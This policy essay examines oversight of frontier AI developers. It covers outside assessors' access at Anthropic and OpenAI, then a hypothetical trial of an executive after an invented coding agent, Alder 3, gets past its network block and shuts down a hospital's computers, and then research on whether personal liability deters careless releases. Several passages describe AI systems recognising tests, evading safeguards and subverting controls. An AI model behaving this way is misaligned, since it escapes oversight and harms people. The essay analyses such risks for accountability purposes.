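METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how much that power can remove. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

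The access also let METR disagree with Anthropic on a specific point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for models trying to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

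| Assessment | What the assessors see | What they can publish | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | The review, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Any part, though it removed nothing |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff, much as an employee would | Its conclusions, with no veto | Some non-public information, but METR can disclose that this happened |
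| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks from December | A handful of models, selected safety tests, and transcripts of earlier runs | Findings about released models only | Non-public information, but Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, for four months | Training, testing and internal use, within an agreed scope | Public reports, including the limits on its work | Confidential information |

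OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not keep Altman's promise.

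The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers may arise inside a company long before release, and that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Under Transluce's terms, the public would not hear about a similar danger in a model that OpenAI never released.

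Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to those they assess, and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The point about authority is right, because METR can't stop a deployment however many reviews it publishes. The charge of dependence is harder to reconcile with METR's later criticism of Anthropic's monitoring and its open account of the redactions. An executive who wants to rely on an assessor should still record such ties. She should also make sure that only the board can end the assessor's access early, so that a manager can't do so in response to a bad finding.

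Under Transluce's agreement, the complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Other developers should do the same. Directors who receive such a report can't later say that confidentiality kept the warning from them. The committee's minutes should record what the directors asked management to do about the warning and by when.

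## How a court should judge the record

In a hypothetical case, Alder 3, the invented coding agent from the release record, gets past its network block on its ninth day in use and shuts down a hospital's computers. Two patients die. Prosecutors charge Maria Lund, who approved the release, with deploying a model that created a serious risk of death. She can avoid conviction by proving that she took reasonable care. The judge has her release record and thousands of internal messages, and also knows what happened after the release, which Lund did not know when she signed.

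### What the judge should ask

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has published guidance for a similar task. The FCA can discipline a senior manager if her firm broke a rule in her area and she failed to take the steps a competent manager would have taken "at that time", in her position and with her responsibilities. The same questions apply to Lund, although she has to prove that she took care, whereas the FCA has to prove that a manager did not.

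The judge would first ask what Lund knew, starting with the test results and the warning from Ana Osei, a tester, that nobody could tell how often Alder recognised a test.

A court would find it harder to decide what Lund should have found out. The FCA holds it against a manager if she didn't seek an adequate explanation of a problem, or didn't get an independent expert opinion where one was appropriate. It also looks for weak monitoring of highly profitable activities, which at an AI developer would include the flagship model.

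The judge should look beyond Lund's job title to learn what she could control. The FCA uses minutes, emails, phone recordings and organisation charts to work out what a manager's role was in practice. If the board gave Lund the testing budget but emails show that the chief executive decided how to spend it, some of the responsibility shifts from her to him. Customers' behaviour is also partly outside her control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would excuse a developer from liability when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, but only if the trick is sophisticated. That seems right, because testers can try simple tricks before release.

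Finally, the judge would ask what Lund did with what she knew. Under the FCA's guidance, a manager who assessed the information carefully, reached a reasonable conclusion and acted on it has not broken the rules, even if her conclusion was wrong.

### Hindsight

People who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked volunteers whether a city should pay for staff to tend a bridge over the winter in case of a flood. The share who said yes was 24 per cent among those who judged before the winter and 56.9 per cent among those who knew that an accident had followed, according to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023).

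Legal training doesn't remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment with 84 German judges, in which those who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) ran two studies with 1,729 participants for *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*. Legal professionals judged a director's decisions more harshly if they knew the company had gone bankrupt. Earlier research on judges is mixed, and in some studies they managed to ignore the outcome.

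Warning people about the bias is not enough. Kneer and Skoczeń tested three remedies in ten experiments, reported in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. The most effective was to give people an expert's estimate of how likely the harm had been beforehand. That would be difficult in Lund's case, because no expert has a reliable figure for a new model, and any expert would have heard about the hospital. The best substitute is an estimate that somebody wrote down before the release. The testers' estimates deserve more weight than Lund's, because the testers had less to gain from a low number.

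The judge should have the expert witnesses explain how the same test results could have been followed by a month without incident. Considering how events could have turned out differently is one of the few techniques that reduce hindsight bias.

### Relying on experts and delegating

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which disrupted services for 1.9 million of them. The bank took until December to fix everything. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on the supplier's assurance that the platform was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of British banks, fined him £81,620 after he settled.

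According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), the supplier's letter partly described what the supplier expected to happen, not what it had done. Some tests were unfinished, and most of the supplier's key subcontractors had attached caveats to their own assurances. Abarca didn't ask for an updated letter before the bank decided to go ahead. He told the board in a single paragraph that he was satisfied with the supplier's confirmation, and the board's papers did not include the letter. Services that had moved to the platform earlier had also had problems. The PRA found that his reliance on the supplier's confirmation was unreasonable, but did not find that he had been reckless or dishonest.

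Lund relied on her testers too, but they had finished their work and reported which runs they left out. If the head of safety had written that he expected no surprises from the remaining tests, Lund would have been in Abarca's position. A judge should expect her to have asked what the tests didn't cover and to have understood the answer well enough to explain it to the board, but not to have rerun the tests.

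A court should apply similar checks to delegation. The FCA asks whether the manager chose someone with enough skill and seniority and then supervised the work. It also expects each manager to inform herself before joining a collective decision, so sitting on a committee doesn't excuse her from reading the papers.

### Trade secrets and legal privilege

An executive who relies on a test in her defence has to let the judge see the results. The developer may object that they contain trade secrets or would help criminals, but the judge can read them in private and let an independent expert examine them under a duty of confidentiality.

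Legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with lawyers secret, is more difficult. Companies sometimes have lawyers commission an investigation in the hope that privilege will cover the report. After a cyberattack on the Australian insurer Medibank, its lawyers hired Deloitte to review the incident. An appeal court decided in 2026 that labelling such a report privileged or involving outside lawyers is not enough to make it privileged. The report's dominant purpose has to be legal, as Clifford Chance's *Legal Professional Privilege and Investigation Reports after Medibank v McClure* (2026) explains. Some of Medibank's other expert reports did qualify, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Privilege after a cyber attack*.

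American judges have disagreed about whether privilege protects lawyers' advice to change research. In a case about teenagers' mental health, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers to "remove" and "block" parts of their work to limit the company's liability. She ruled that the messages were not privileged, because privilege doesn't cover advice that furthers a fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*). An appeal court let the ruling stand in July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reports. But in June a federal magistrate judge had upheld privilege over messages between a Meta employee and its lawyers about changing a slide deck, though the judge ordered Meta to hand over more versions of the deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). Comparing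 drafts is a good way to find out whether someone softened a tester's warning, even if the lawyers' emails stay secret.

Privilege can also hurt an executive who did nothing wrong. Under American law, privilege belongs to the company, so if Lund has left Fernhill and the company wants to blame her, it could withhold documents she needs for her defence. Developers should therefore keep test results, objections and approvals in an ordinary file, separate from legal advice, and the law should give an accused executive access to that file.

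### What other developers do

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale struck. Each lost a barge off New Jersey. The masters of other tows had heard a weather forecast and taken shelter. The radios on the two tugs belonged to their masters personally and did not work. The tugs' owner pointed out that towing companies did not generally supply radios, and only one did.

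In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but thought a whole industry might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The industry had no settled custom on radios, and Hand said that the companies that had thought them necessary were right "and the others too slack".

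*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies the case to frontier AI and argues that voluntary standards already have some force in negligence law, though following them doesn't prove that a developer was careful. Developers also largely set these standards themselves. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that a developer selects the risks to consider, sets the thresholds and then judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. This makes agreement among the few frontier developers even weaker evidence of care.

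Disagreement among developers is more useful. If one developer checks that its test networks are cut off from the internet and another doesn't, the second should have to explain why. But Hand's remark about the slack companies goes too far when applied to untested precautions. A radio was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is an experiment, so another developer is not careless just for not adopting it.

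A judge can also look at how other companies responded to the same warning, as Hand did with the tows that took shelter. Anthropic's prompt review of its cyber tests after the Hugging Face break-in could be used for such a comparison.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have pumped it out, but the attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. An owner who omits the precaution is liable if

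*B* < *P* × *L*.

When a precaution reduces a danger without removing it, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose delaying a model for three months would cost its developer $300 million, and a disaster would cost $100 billion. The delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of a disaster by 0.3 percentage points. A cut of 0.5 points prevents $500 million of expected harm (0.005 × $100 billion), so the formula requires the delay. A cut of 0.2 points prevents only $200 million, so the executive may release the model without it.

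Nobody can measure the probability that precisely. Suppose the delay would remove the danger entirely, so that the question is whether the original risk was 0.5 or 0.2 per cent. Even if developers had already released 300 models just like this one without a disaster, that record would hardly settle the question, because it would occur about 22 per cent of the time if the risk were 0.5 per cent and 55 per cent of the time if it were 0.2 per cent.

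*Operational Agency* (2026) is too optimistic about rare disasters when it suggests that internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses the formula needs. Hand (1949), in *Moisan v. Loftus*, wrote that the necessary statistics "never are" available and called such calculations "illusory", useful at most for showing which factor matters in a case. According to Wright's *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions and never applied it.

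An honest record would give the break-even figure and every estimate, with the reasons behind each. Suppose three advisers think the delay would cut the probability by 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Two of the three estimates are below break-even, so the executive could truthfully write that most of her advisers thought the delay was not justified. But if she trusts them equally, she should use the average, 0.5 points, and the formula requires her to wait. She should also record that the answer depends almost entirely on one adviser's estimate, and what she did to check it.

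The formula works better for cheap precautions. A $2 million test is worth running if it cuts the probability of the same disaster by 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000, so the advisers' disagreement wouldn't matter. An executive can also use the formula to find a better option. If the full delay cuts the probability by 0.2 points, it prevents $200 million of expected harm and isn't worth its $300 million cost. But a limited release that costs $50 million and cuts the probability by 0.15 points prevents $150 million of expected harm, so the executive should choose that.

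A judge shouldn't convict an executive just because he estimates 0.4 points and she estimated 0.2. He should ask whether she reported the estimates fairly and considered cheaper options. If reasonable estimates fall on both sides of break-even, she should normally have waited, because strangers would suffer most of the harm while her company would keep the profit.

### Whether a rival's speed can justify a release

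An executive might answer that a competitor was about to release a similar model. Much of the $300 million would then be sales lost to the competitor, which hurts her company but still leaves customers with a model. If those sales make up $200 million of the cost, the loss to society is only $100 million, and the break-even point falls from 0.3 to 0.1 points. Hand counted the barge owner's own burden, so a court could use the full $300 million, but it shouldn't treat losing to a competitor as a reason to risk other people's lives.

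An executive might also argue that her model is safer than a competitor's. This helps her defence only if her release would keep people from using the competitor's model. If both models end up in use, hers adds to the danger. If judges accepted the argument from everyone, each developer could cite a less careful one, and the least careful would set the standard for all.

A rival's speed could justify some releases. Suppose a competitor will publish a model next week that finds flaws in hospital software, and an executive's own model could help hospitals fix those flaws first. People could die if she waited. She would need solid evidence of the competitor's plans, dated before her decision, and a reason to think her model would help defenders more than attackers. Even then, this would justify giving the model only to hospitals and software companies.

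### A list of steps or an open standard

A legislature could spare judges much of this work by creating a safe harbour for anyone who completes a listed set of steps. Executives would know in advance what to do, and judges could check whether they did it. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that requirements should be auditable because most judges and juries lack the machine-learning expertise to decide whether an AI system's outputs were reasonable. A safe harbour can also reward openness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for bad faith.

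Like New Zealand's approved codes, a safe harbour protects even an executive who knows about a danger missing from the list. Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected companies on still easier terms. An open standard of reasonable care covers new dangers as soon as someone could have discovered them. But executives may not learn what the standard requires until their trial, when everyone deciding their case knows what went wrong.

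A middle course would be to presume that an executive who completes the listed steps took reasonable care. A prosecutor could rebut this presumption with credible evidence that a step lacked substance or that the executive ignored a danger outside the list. The executive would then have to prove in the usual way that she took reasonable care. If the prosecutor instead had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did not, the presumption would protect her almost as well as a safe harbour.

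| What the executive did | Safe harbour | Open standard | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed every step but ignored a warning about an unlisted danger | Escapes liability | Liable | Liable, unless she can justify ignoring the warning |
| Replaced an outdated listed test with a better one | Loses her protection | Escapes if she proves it was better | Escapes if she proves it was better |
| Completed every step, but the model failed in a way nobody could have foreseen | Escapes liability | Should escape, but hindsight may count against her | Escapes, unless the prosecutor has evidence against her |

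The presumption is the best of the three approaches for frontier models. A regulator would have to update the list of steps at least as often as developers change their tests, and an outsider should be able to check each step, such as fixing the limits before testing starts.

### Telling diligence from paper

A judge can begin by asking whether any document changed a decision. At Fernhill, Osei's objection led Lund to restrict Alder's internet access, and Lund approved only 40 of the planned 400 customers. Such changes can be staged. If the sales team's January forecast already assumed 40 customers, the plan listed 400 to make Lund look cautious.

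Bad results should be in the file as well. Fernhill's record includes the runs in which Alder mentioned being tested, and an admission that break-ins were still possible. If a file contains only successes, either the tests were too easy or someone removed the failures, and a court should be able to tell which from the raw logs. Fabricated evidence should count heavily against an executive. In *Anna C*, Hand treated the attendant's made-up story as evidence that the man had no excuse for being away, and a judge could treat a backdated risk assessment the same way.

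The judge should also find out whether anyone checked the safeguard itself. The owner of the barges lost in the 1928 gale claimed to have used due diligence to make them seaworthy. Hand rejected the claim partly because the pump inspections had been perfunctory, and proper ones would have prevented the loss. Fernhill's testers did attack the network block, so Lund's record is better than the barge owner's. But they spent only a day on it, and Alder got through on its ninth day in use. The verdict could depend on whether a careful executive would have given the testers a week.

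## Evidence on whether personal liability makes decisions safer

Even if a court judges Maria Lund's record perfectly, its verdict will protect the next hospital only if other executives take more care because they fear a trial like hers. In 1978 Justice Dickson observed that nobody had shown that absolute liability makes people more careful. Since then economists and criminologists have measured how managers respond to legal risk, though not at AI companies. No frontier AI law in force makes an executive personally liable for a careless release, so no study could have measured whether such a law changes what AI executives do.

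### Why a fine on the company may not move an executive

According to deterrence theory, people obey the law when they expect the authorities to detect an offence and punish it severely. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) point out in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* that the risk of detection is generally low for companies and that fines are often smaller than the harm caused. Even a fine large enough to worry a company may not deter the person who makes the decision.

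Suppose an executive can skip a month of testing. The chance of a serious accident is 5 per cent with the testing and 15 per cent without it. Skipping it earns the company an extra $100 million, but an accident brings a $2 billion fine. The extra 10 percentage points of risk cost the company $200 million on average, so it should run the tests. But the executive owns 0.1 per cent of the shares and gets a $1 million bonus for launching on time. If she skips the testing, she loses $100,000 on her shares on average and still comes out $900,000 ahead.

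A personal penalty can reverse her calculation. Suppose the law allows no defence and prosecutors convict the executive after one accident in four. Skipping the test raises her chance of conviction from 1.25 to 3.75 per cent, so a conviction would have to cost her $36 million to outweigh the $900,000. With a due diligence defence, running the test protects her from conviction even if an accident follows. Skipping it then raises her chance of conviction from zero to 3.75 per cent, so a conviction would have to cost her only $24 million. As long as courts can recognise reasonable care, the defence gives her more reason to take care than absolute liability does.

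Real fines, such as those on Anthony Gibson of the Port of Auckland and Carlos Abarca of TSB, are far smaller. A legislature that relies on modest fines should not expect them to outweigh a bonus, though prison or the end of a career could be a much greater loss to an executive. The calculation also assumes that executives care only about money, which is unfair to most of them.

### Officers' duties and workplace injuries

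*Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) is the most relevant study of outcomes. In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), Delaware's Supreme Court held explicitly for the first time that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. The study tests whether this ruling made workplaces safer. It compares the change in injury rates between 2006 and 2011 at workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with the change at similar workplaces, in the same industries, whose owners were incorporated elsewhere. This removes trends that affected both groups.

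After the ruling, the Delaware workplaces had 0.64 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers than expected from the comparison group, a fall of about 8 per cent from the average rate of 8.1. Severe injuries fell by about 10.5 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2009 and diverged a year after the ruling.

Differences between companies support the explanation that officers changed their behaviour. Injuries fell further at companies where none of the executives responsible for risk, such as the heads of finance, law and compliance, sat on the board. The ruling changed those executives' legal position the most. The fall was also larger at companies that already had a risk management system, perhaps because officers enforced existing rules more strictly. It was smaller at companies that were short of money, and an AI executive who fears liability but can't pay for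 more testing may be in a similar position to their officers.

The study covers many workplaces but only one ruling, in one state, during a financial crisis. Anything else that affected Delaware companies differently in 2009 could have produced the same result. Shen and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how profits, share returns or employment growth changed around the crisis, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. It is harder to check whether officers who feared a lawsuit recorded fewer injuries instead of preventing them, which might have happened because employers supplied the injury figures.

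Other evidence, however, suggests that liability can make executives more candid. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research by Levy, Shalev and Zur, which found that after the same ruling, finance chiefs without a board seat disclosed bad news sooner. If liability had the same effect on a head of AI safety testing, that could matter more than any change in her own decisions, because it would give others time to act.

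*Gantler* concerned a civil duty to the company, which differs considerably from a criminal offence of releasing a model without reasonable care. The officer duties in Australian and New Zealand safety law are closer to that offence. New Zealand introduced its duty as part of a wider overhaul, so researchers could not tell from a later fall in injuries which change caused it. Australian states adopted theirs in different years, which gives researchers a better chance of separating the duty's effect from national trends.

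### Laws that made it harder to sue directors

If the threat of being sued makes directors careful, reducing that threat should make them less careful. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 American states passed universal demand laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to sue before they bring a derivative suit, even when asking would be futile. Delaware makes an exception for futile requests.

Product recalls are the closest comparison to withdrawing an AI model. A recall costs money and embarrasses managers immediately, while lawsuits over a failure to recall may be years away. The American Marketing Association's *The Boeing Lesson* (2024) describes a study of more than 30 years of data that found companies were almost 30 per cent less likely to announce a recall if they were incorporated in states with universal demand laws, which make it harder for shareholders to sue directors and officers.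 Better products did not seem to explain the difference. In The Conversation's *Sue me if you can*, the researchers add that these companies also issued recalls later.

Other researchers used the same laws to study other kinds of conduct. *Litigation pressure and pollution* (Ahmed and Mertzanis, 2025) estimated that large American companies emitted 48 per cent more greenhouse gas after their states adopted the laws. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Freund, Nguyen and Phan, 2023) found that companies scored lower on social responsibility when shareholders had weaker rights to sue. *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?* (Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma, 2025) found that, after the laws were adopted, insiders made more profitable trades in their own companies' shares and sold more before bad earnings news.

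The laws may also have had benefits. According to *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation*, companies invested more in research and produced more valuable patents after shareholder suits became harder to bring. If that is right, personal liability discourages some useful risks as well as dangerous ones.

All these findings depend on the laws having reduced the threat of being sued, which may not have happened. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, collected derivative suits against American public companies from 1996 to 2015 and found that the laws had no meaningful effect on the number of suits. In a summary of that work, Toynbee (2021) explains that such suits were rare in the adopting states before and after the change. A shareholder whose request the board refuses can still argue in court that the refusal was improper. States also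 usually passed the laws as part of broader revisions to company law, so another change in the same revision could have caused an apparent effect.

Managers might still have felt safer, even if the number of suits stayed the same. Donelson and colleagues tested this by looking at accounting, disclosure, executive pay and corporate governance. Small changes to the statistical model altered the results, and several outcomes had started to change before the laws passed. They did not test recalls or emissions, so their criticism does not refute those findings. But agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because one mistaken assumption could have biased them all.

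The emissions figure is particularly hard to believe. Toynbee reports that derivative suits without a related securities case mostly concern matters such as excessive pay and bad mergers, so it would be surprising if a procedural change to those suits raised emissions by almost half. The recall result is more plausible because a director can easily imagine shareholders suing over a product she knew to be dangerous, but it too needs support from evidence on a change in the law that clearly altered the risk of a suit.

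### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior British bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing what she answers for, and the firm keeps a map of its management showing regulators who is responsible for what. Each manager must take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under control and within the rules.

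In the Prudential Regulation Authority's survey for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. Firms gave examples such as clearer board responsibilities and better handovers when a senior manager left.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the respondents represented less than 10 per cent of the firms concerned. But about 120 firms can represent 1,500 if they are well chosen. The main problem is that the respondents were telling their own regulator whether its rules worked, so they had an obvious reason to answer favourably. The regulator advised caution for this reason.

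A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. Employees have less reason to flatter a regulator, but the survey had no comparison group, and other reforms under way at British banks could also explain the rise.

The administrative records show less change than the surveys. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the Prudential Regulation Authority could not confirm that the regime had increased such cuts. In about four and a half years, the regulator received only 16 reports of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, in an industry with about 7,850 senior management roles.

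Enforcement was also rare. Between January 2016 and the 2020 evaluation, the authority opened investigations into 26 people, and the cases it had finished mostly concerned older rules. Lawther (2020), in *Is the Senior Managers & Certification Regime ‘fit for purpose’?*, reported that the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had taken one enforcement action under the regime in nearly five years. Abarca was not fined until 2023. The low count could mean either that managers were behaving well or that they had little to fear.

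The regime seems most useful to regulators before anything goes wrong. When supervisors find a problem, they increasingly ask the firm to name the senior manager who will fix it. About 70 per cent of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. A regulator could likewise ask an AI developer which officer will close a gap in its monitoring and by what date.

The evaluation assessed whether the regime met its stated aims, which were to encourage individuals to take more responsibility and to make it easier to hold them to account. It did not compare losses, failures or harm to customers with what would have happened under the old rules, so none of this shows that the regime made banks safer.

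Since then, the debate has moved towards the regime's cost. In *Review of the senior managers & certification regime*, Ryder, Johnson and colleagues describe the reviews that the Treasury and both regulators began after the government's Edinburgh Reforms of 2022, a package meant to promote growth and competitiveness. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to cut the number of roles that need a regulator's advance approval and to remove the certification of less senior staff from statute. A legislature that borrows from Britain should therefore separate the named responsibilities, which are useful and cost little, from the approvals and annual certificates that accompany them.

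### Punishment, inspection and publicity

Reviews of research on corporate crime have found little evidence that punishment alone deters it. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulation and mixtures of these. Among the single approaches, only regulation had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that effect varied between types of study. Mixtures deterred both companies and individuals more consistently.

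The larger review on which that article builds looked separately at how punitive sanctions affect individuals. Eleven of its results were correlations, where zero means no effect, and they averaged 0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.14). Simpson and colleagues also found that weaker research designs tended to produce stronger signs of deterrence, so some of the encouraging older findings may be false.

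CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a page from the US Justice Department, relies on the 2014 review to rate these strategies "Ineffective". That rating is too strong, because the confidence interval is compatible with a modest benefit and the reviewers thought there were too few good studies for firm conclusions. They could not estimate the effect of new laws on individual offenders. Regulation worked most consistently on individuals in the review's 2014 version, but on companies in its 2016 version. An evidence map from the research organisation 3ie rates confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as "low".

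The evidence on inspections is better. California chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for safety inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 18 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The study found no detectable harm to jobs, sales or company survival.

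Levine and colleagues counted workers' compensation claims rather than use employers' injury logs. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) explained that the logs depend on how thoroughly employers record injuries. Recorded injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. The same weakness could affect the *Gantler* study, and it would be worse in AI, where a developer controls nearly all the evidence about how its models behave.

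Levine compared the design to a clinical trial, but the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence only moderate. California picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it picked from and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study of a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random, supports the result. It found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. Inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing workplaces better.

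Publicizing a penalty can improve compliance at companies that inspectors never visit. From 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) generally issued a press release when a penalty exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that cutoff to measure the press releases' effect on other workplaces. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that similar workplaces within about three miles had 73 per cent fewer violations after a press release. By Johnson's estimate, OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

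Employers improved in response to the publicity only where unions were strong. AI researchers rarely have a union, but many could find another job quickly, which may give them similar power. Publicity would be less useful for dangers that outsiders can't understand or that a developer can keep secret.

These tools can work alongside personal liability. If an inspector finds that staff skipped a test, a prosecutor could use that evidence against the officer who approved the release. The officer then has much more reason to expect a penalty than if prosecutors could act only after an accident.

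### Rare and very large AI harms

The injury studies measure frequent events. At the workplaces Shen and colleagues examined, about eight in every 100 full-time workers were injured each year, so officers could see whether a new precaution helped. They can't learn this way about a disaster that has never happened, and better control of everyday accidents doesn't guarantee better control of catastrophes. In 2010, the year after *Gantler*, an explosion killed 29 miners at a mine belonging to Massey Energy, a Delaware company. One explosion does not refute an average fall in injuries, but it was the kind of event that lawmakers would most want an AI law to prevent.

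The threat of personal liability also deters less when disasters are rare. Suppose skipping the month of testing raises the chance of disaster from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent, instead of from 5 to 15 per cent. The added risk is a hundredth as large, but the bonus, shares, company fine and due diligence defence stay the same.

| When the executive faces punishment | Her chance of punishment if she skips the test | What the punishment must cost her to outweigh the gain |
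|---|---|---|
| After one in four fairly common accidents | 3.75 per cent | $24 million |
| After one in four rare disasters | 0.0375 per cent | $2.9 billion |
| After a regulator audits half of all releases and finds the skipped test, with or without harm | 50 per cent | $2.2 million |

A severe sentence for causing a catastrophe may be just, but it is a poor way to prevent one, because no court can impose a punishment that most executives would consider as bad as losing $2.9 billion. The punishment needed could be even larger, because an executive may expect to have left the company before the disaster, or think that investigators will never trace it to her decision. In the worst cases, there might be no working court to try her.

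Audits are different because they can lead to punishment for skipping a test even if no one has been harmed. An executive who doubts that her model could ever kill anyone may still believe that an auditor will check her release record next month. This strengthens the case for offences that prosecutors can charge before anyone dies. Research on inspections supports such offences more directly than research on lawsuits does, although the inspection research covered companies rather than the personal liability of their officers.

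Smaller AI incidents, like those OpenAI has disclosed, are frequent enough to study. If a legislature introduced a personal duty, researchers could track how often agents got past their restrictions, how quickly staff answered alerts and how many releases went ahead with a required test unfinished. Outside assessors should count these, since a liable executive has a reason to report fewer incidents. A regulator could also choose some releases at random for a full audit and compare their outcomes with those of unaudited releases. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a carefully designed study might need years to detect a change the size of the 9 per cent fall in workplace injuries.

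## Why liability produces paperwork, and which rules limit it

An executive who fears prosecution can make her model safer or make her paperwork look better. Improving the paperwork is usually quicker and cheaper, and it protects her just as well if judges can't tell whether the model is actually safer.

### How documents come to stand for care

A judge can read a testing policy in an hour, but experts may need months to find out whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model. Lawyers notice which documents help in court and advise their clients to produce them. Once most companies have these documents, judges start to treat them as the normal sign of care, and a company without them looks careless even if its product is safer.

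In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec examined American rules that reduce a company's liability if it has an effective compliance programme. She argued that the outward signs of such a programme are "easily mimicked" and that courts struggle to judge whether it works, particularly after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore reduce its liability cheaply. An honest company has to buy the same codes and training even if they don't help, or risk a harsher penalty after an accident.

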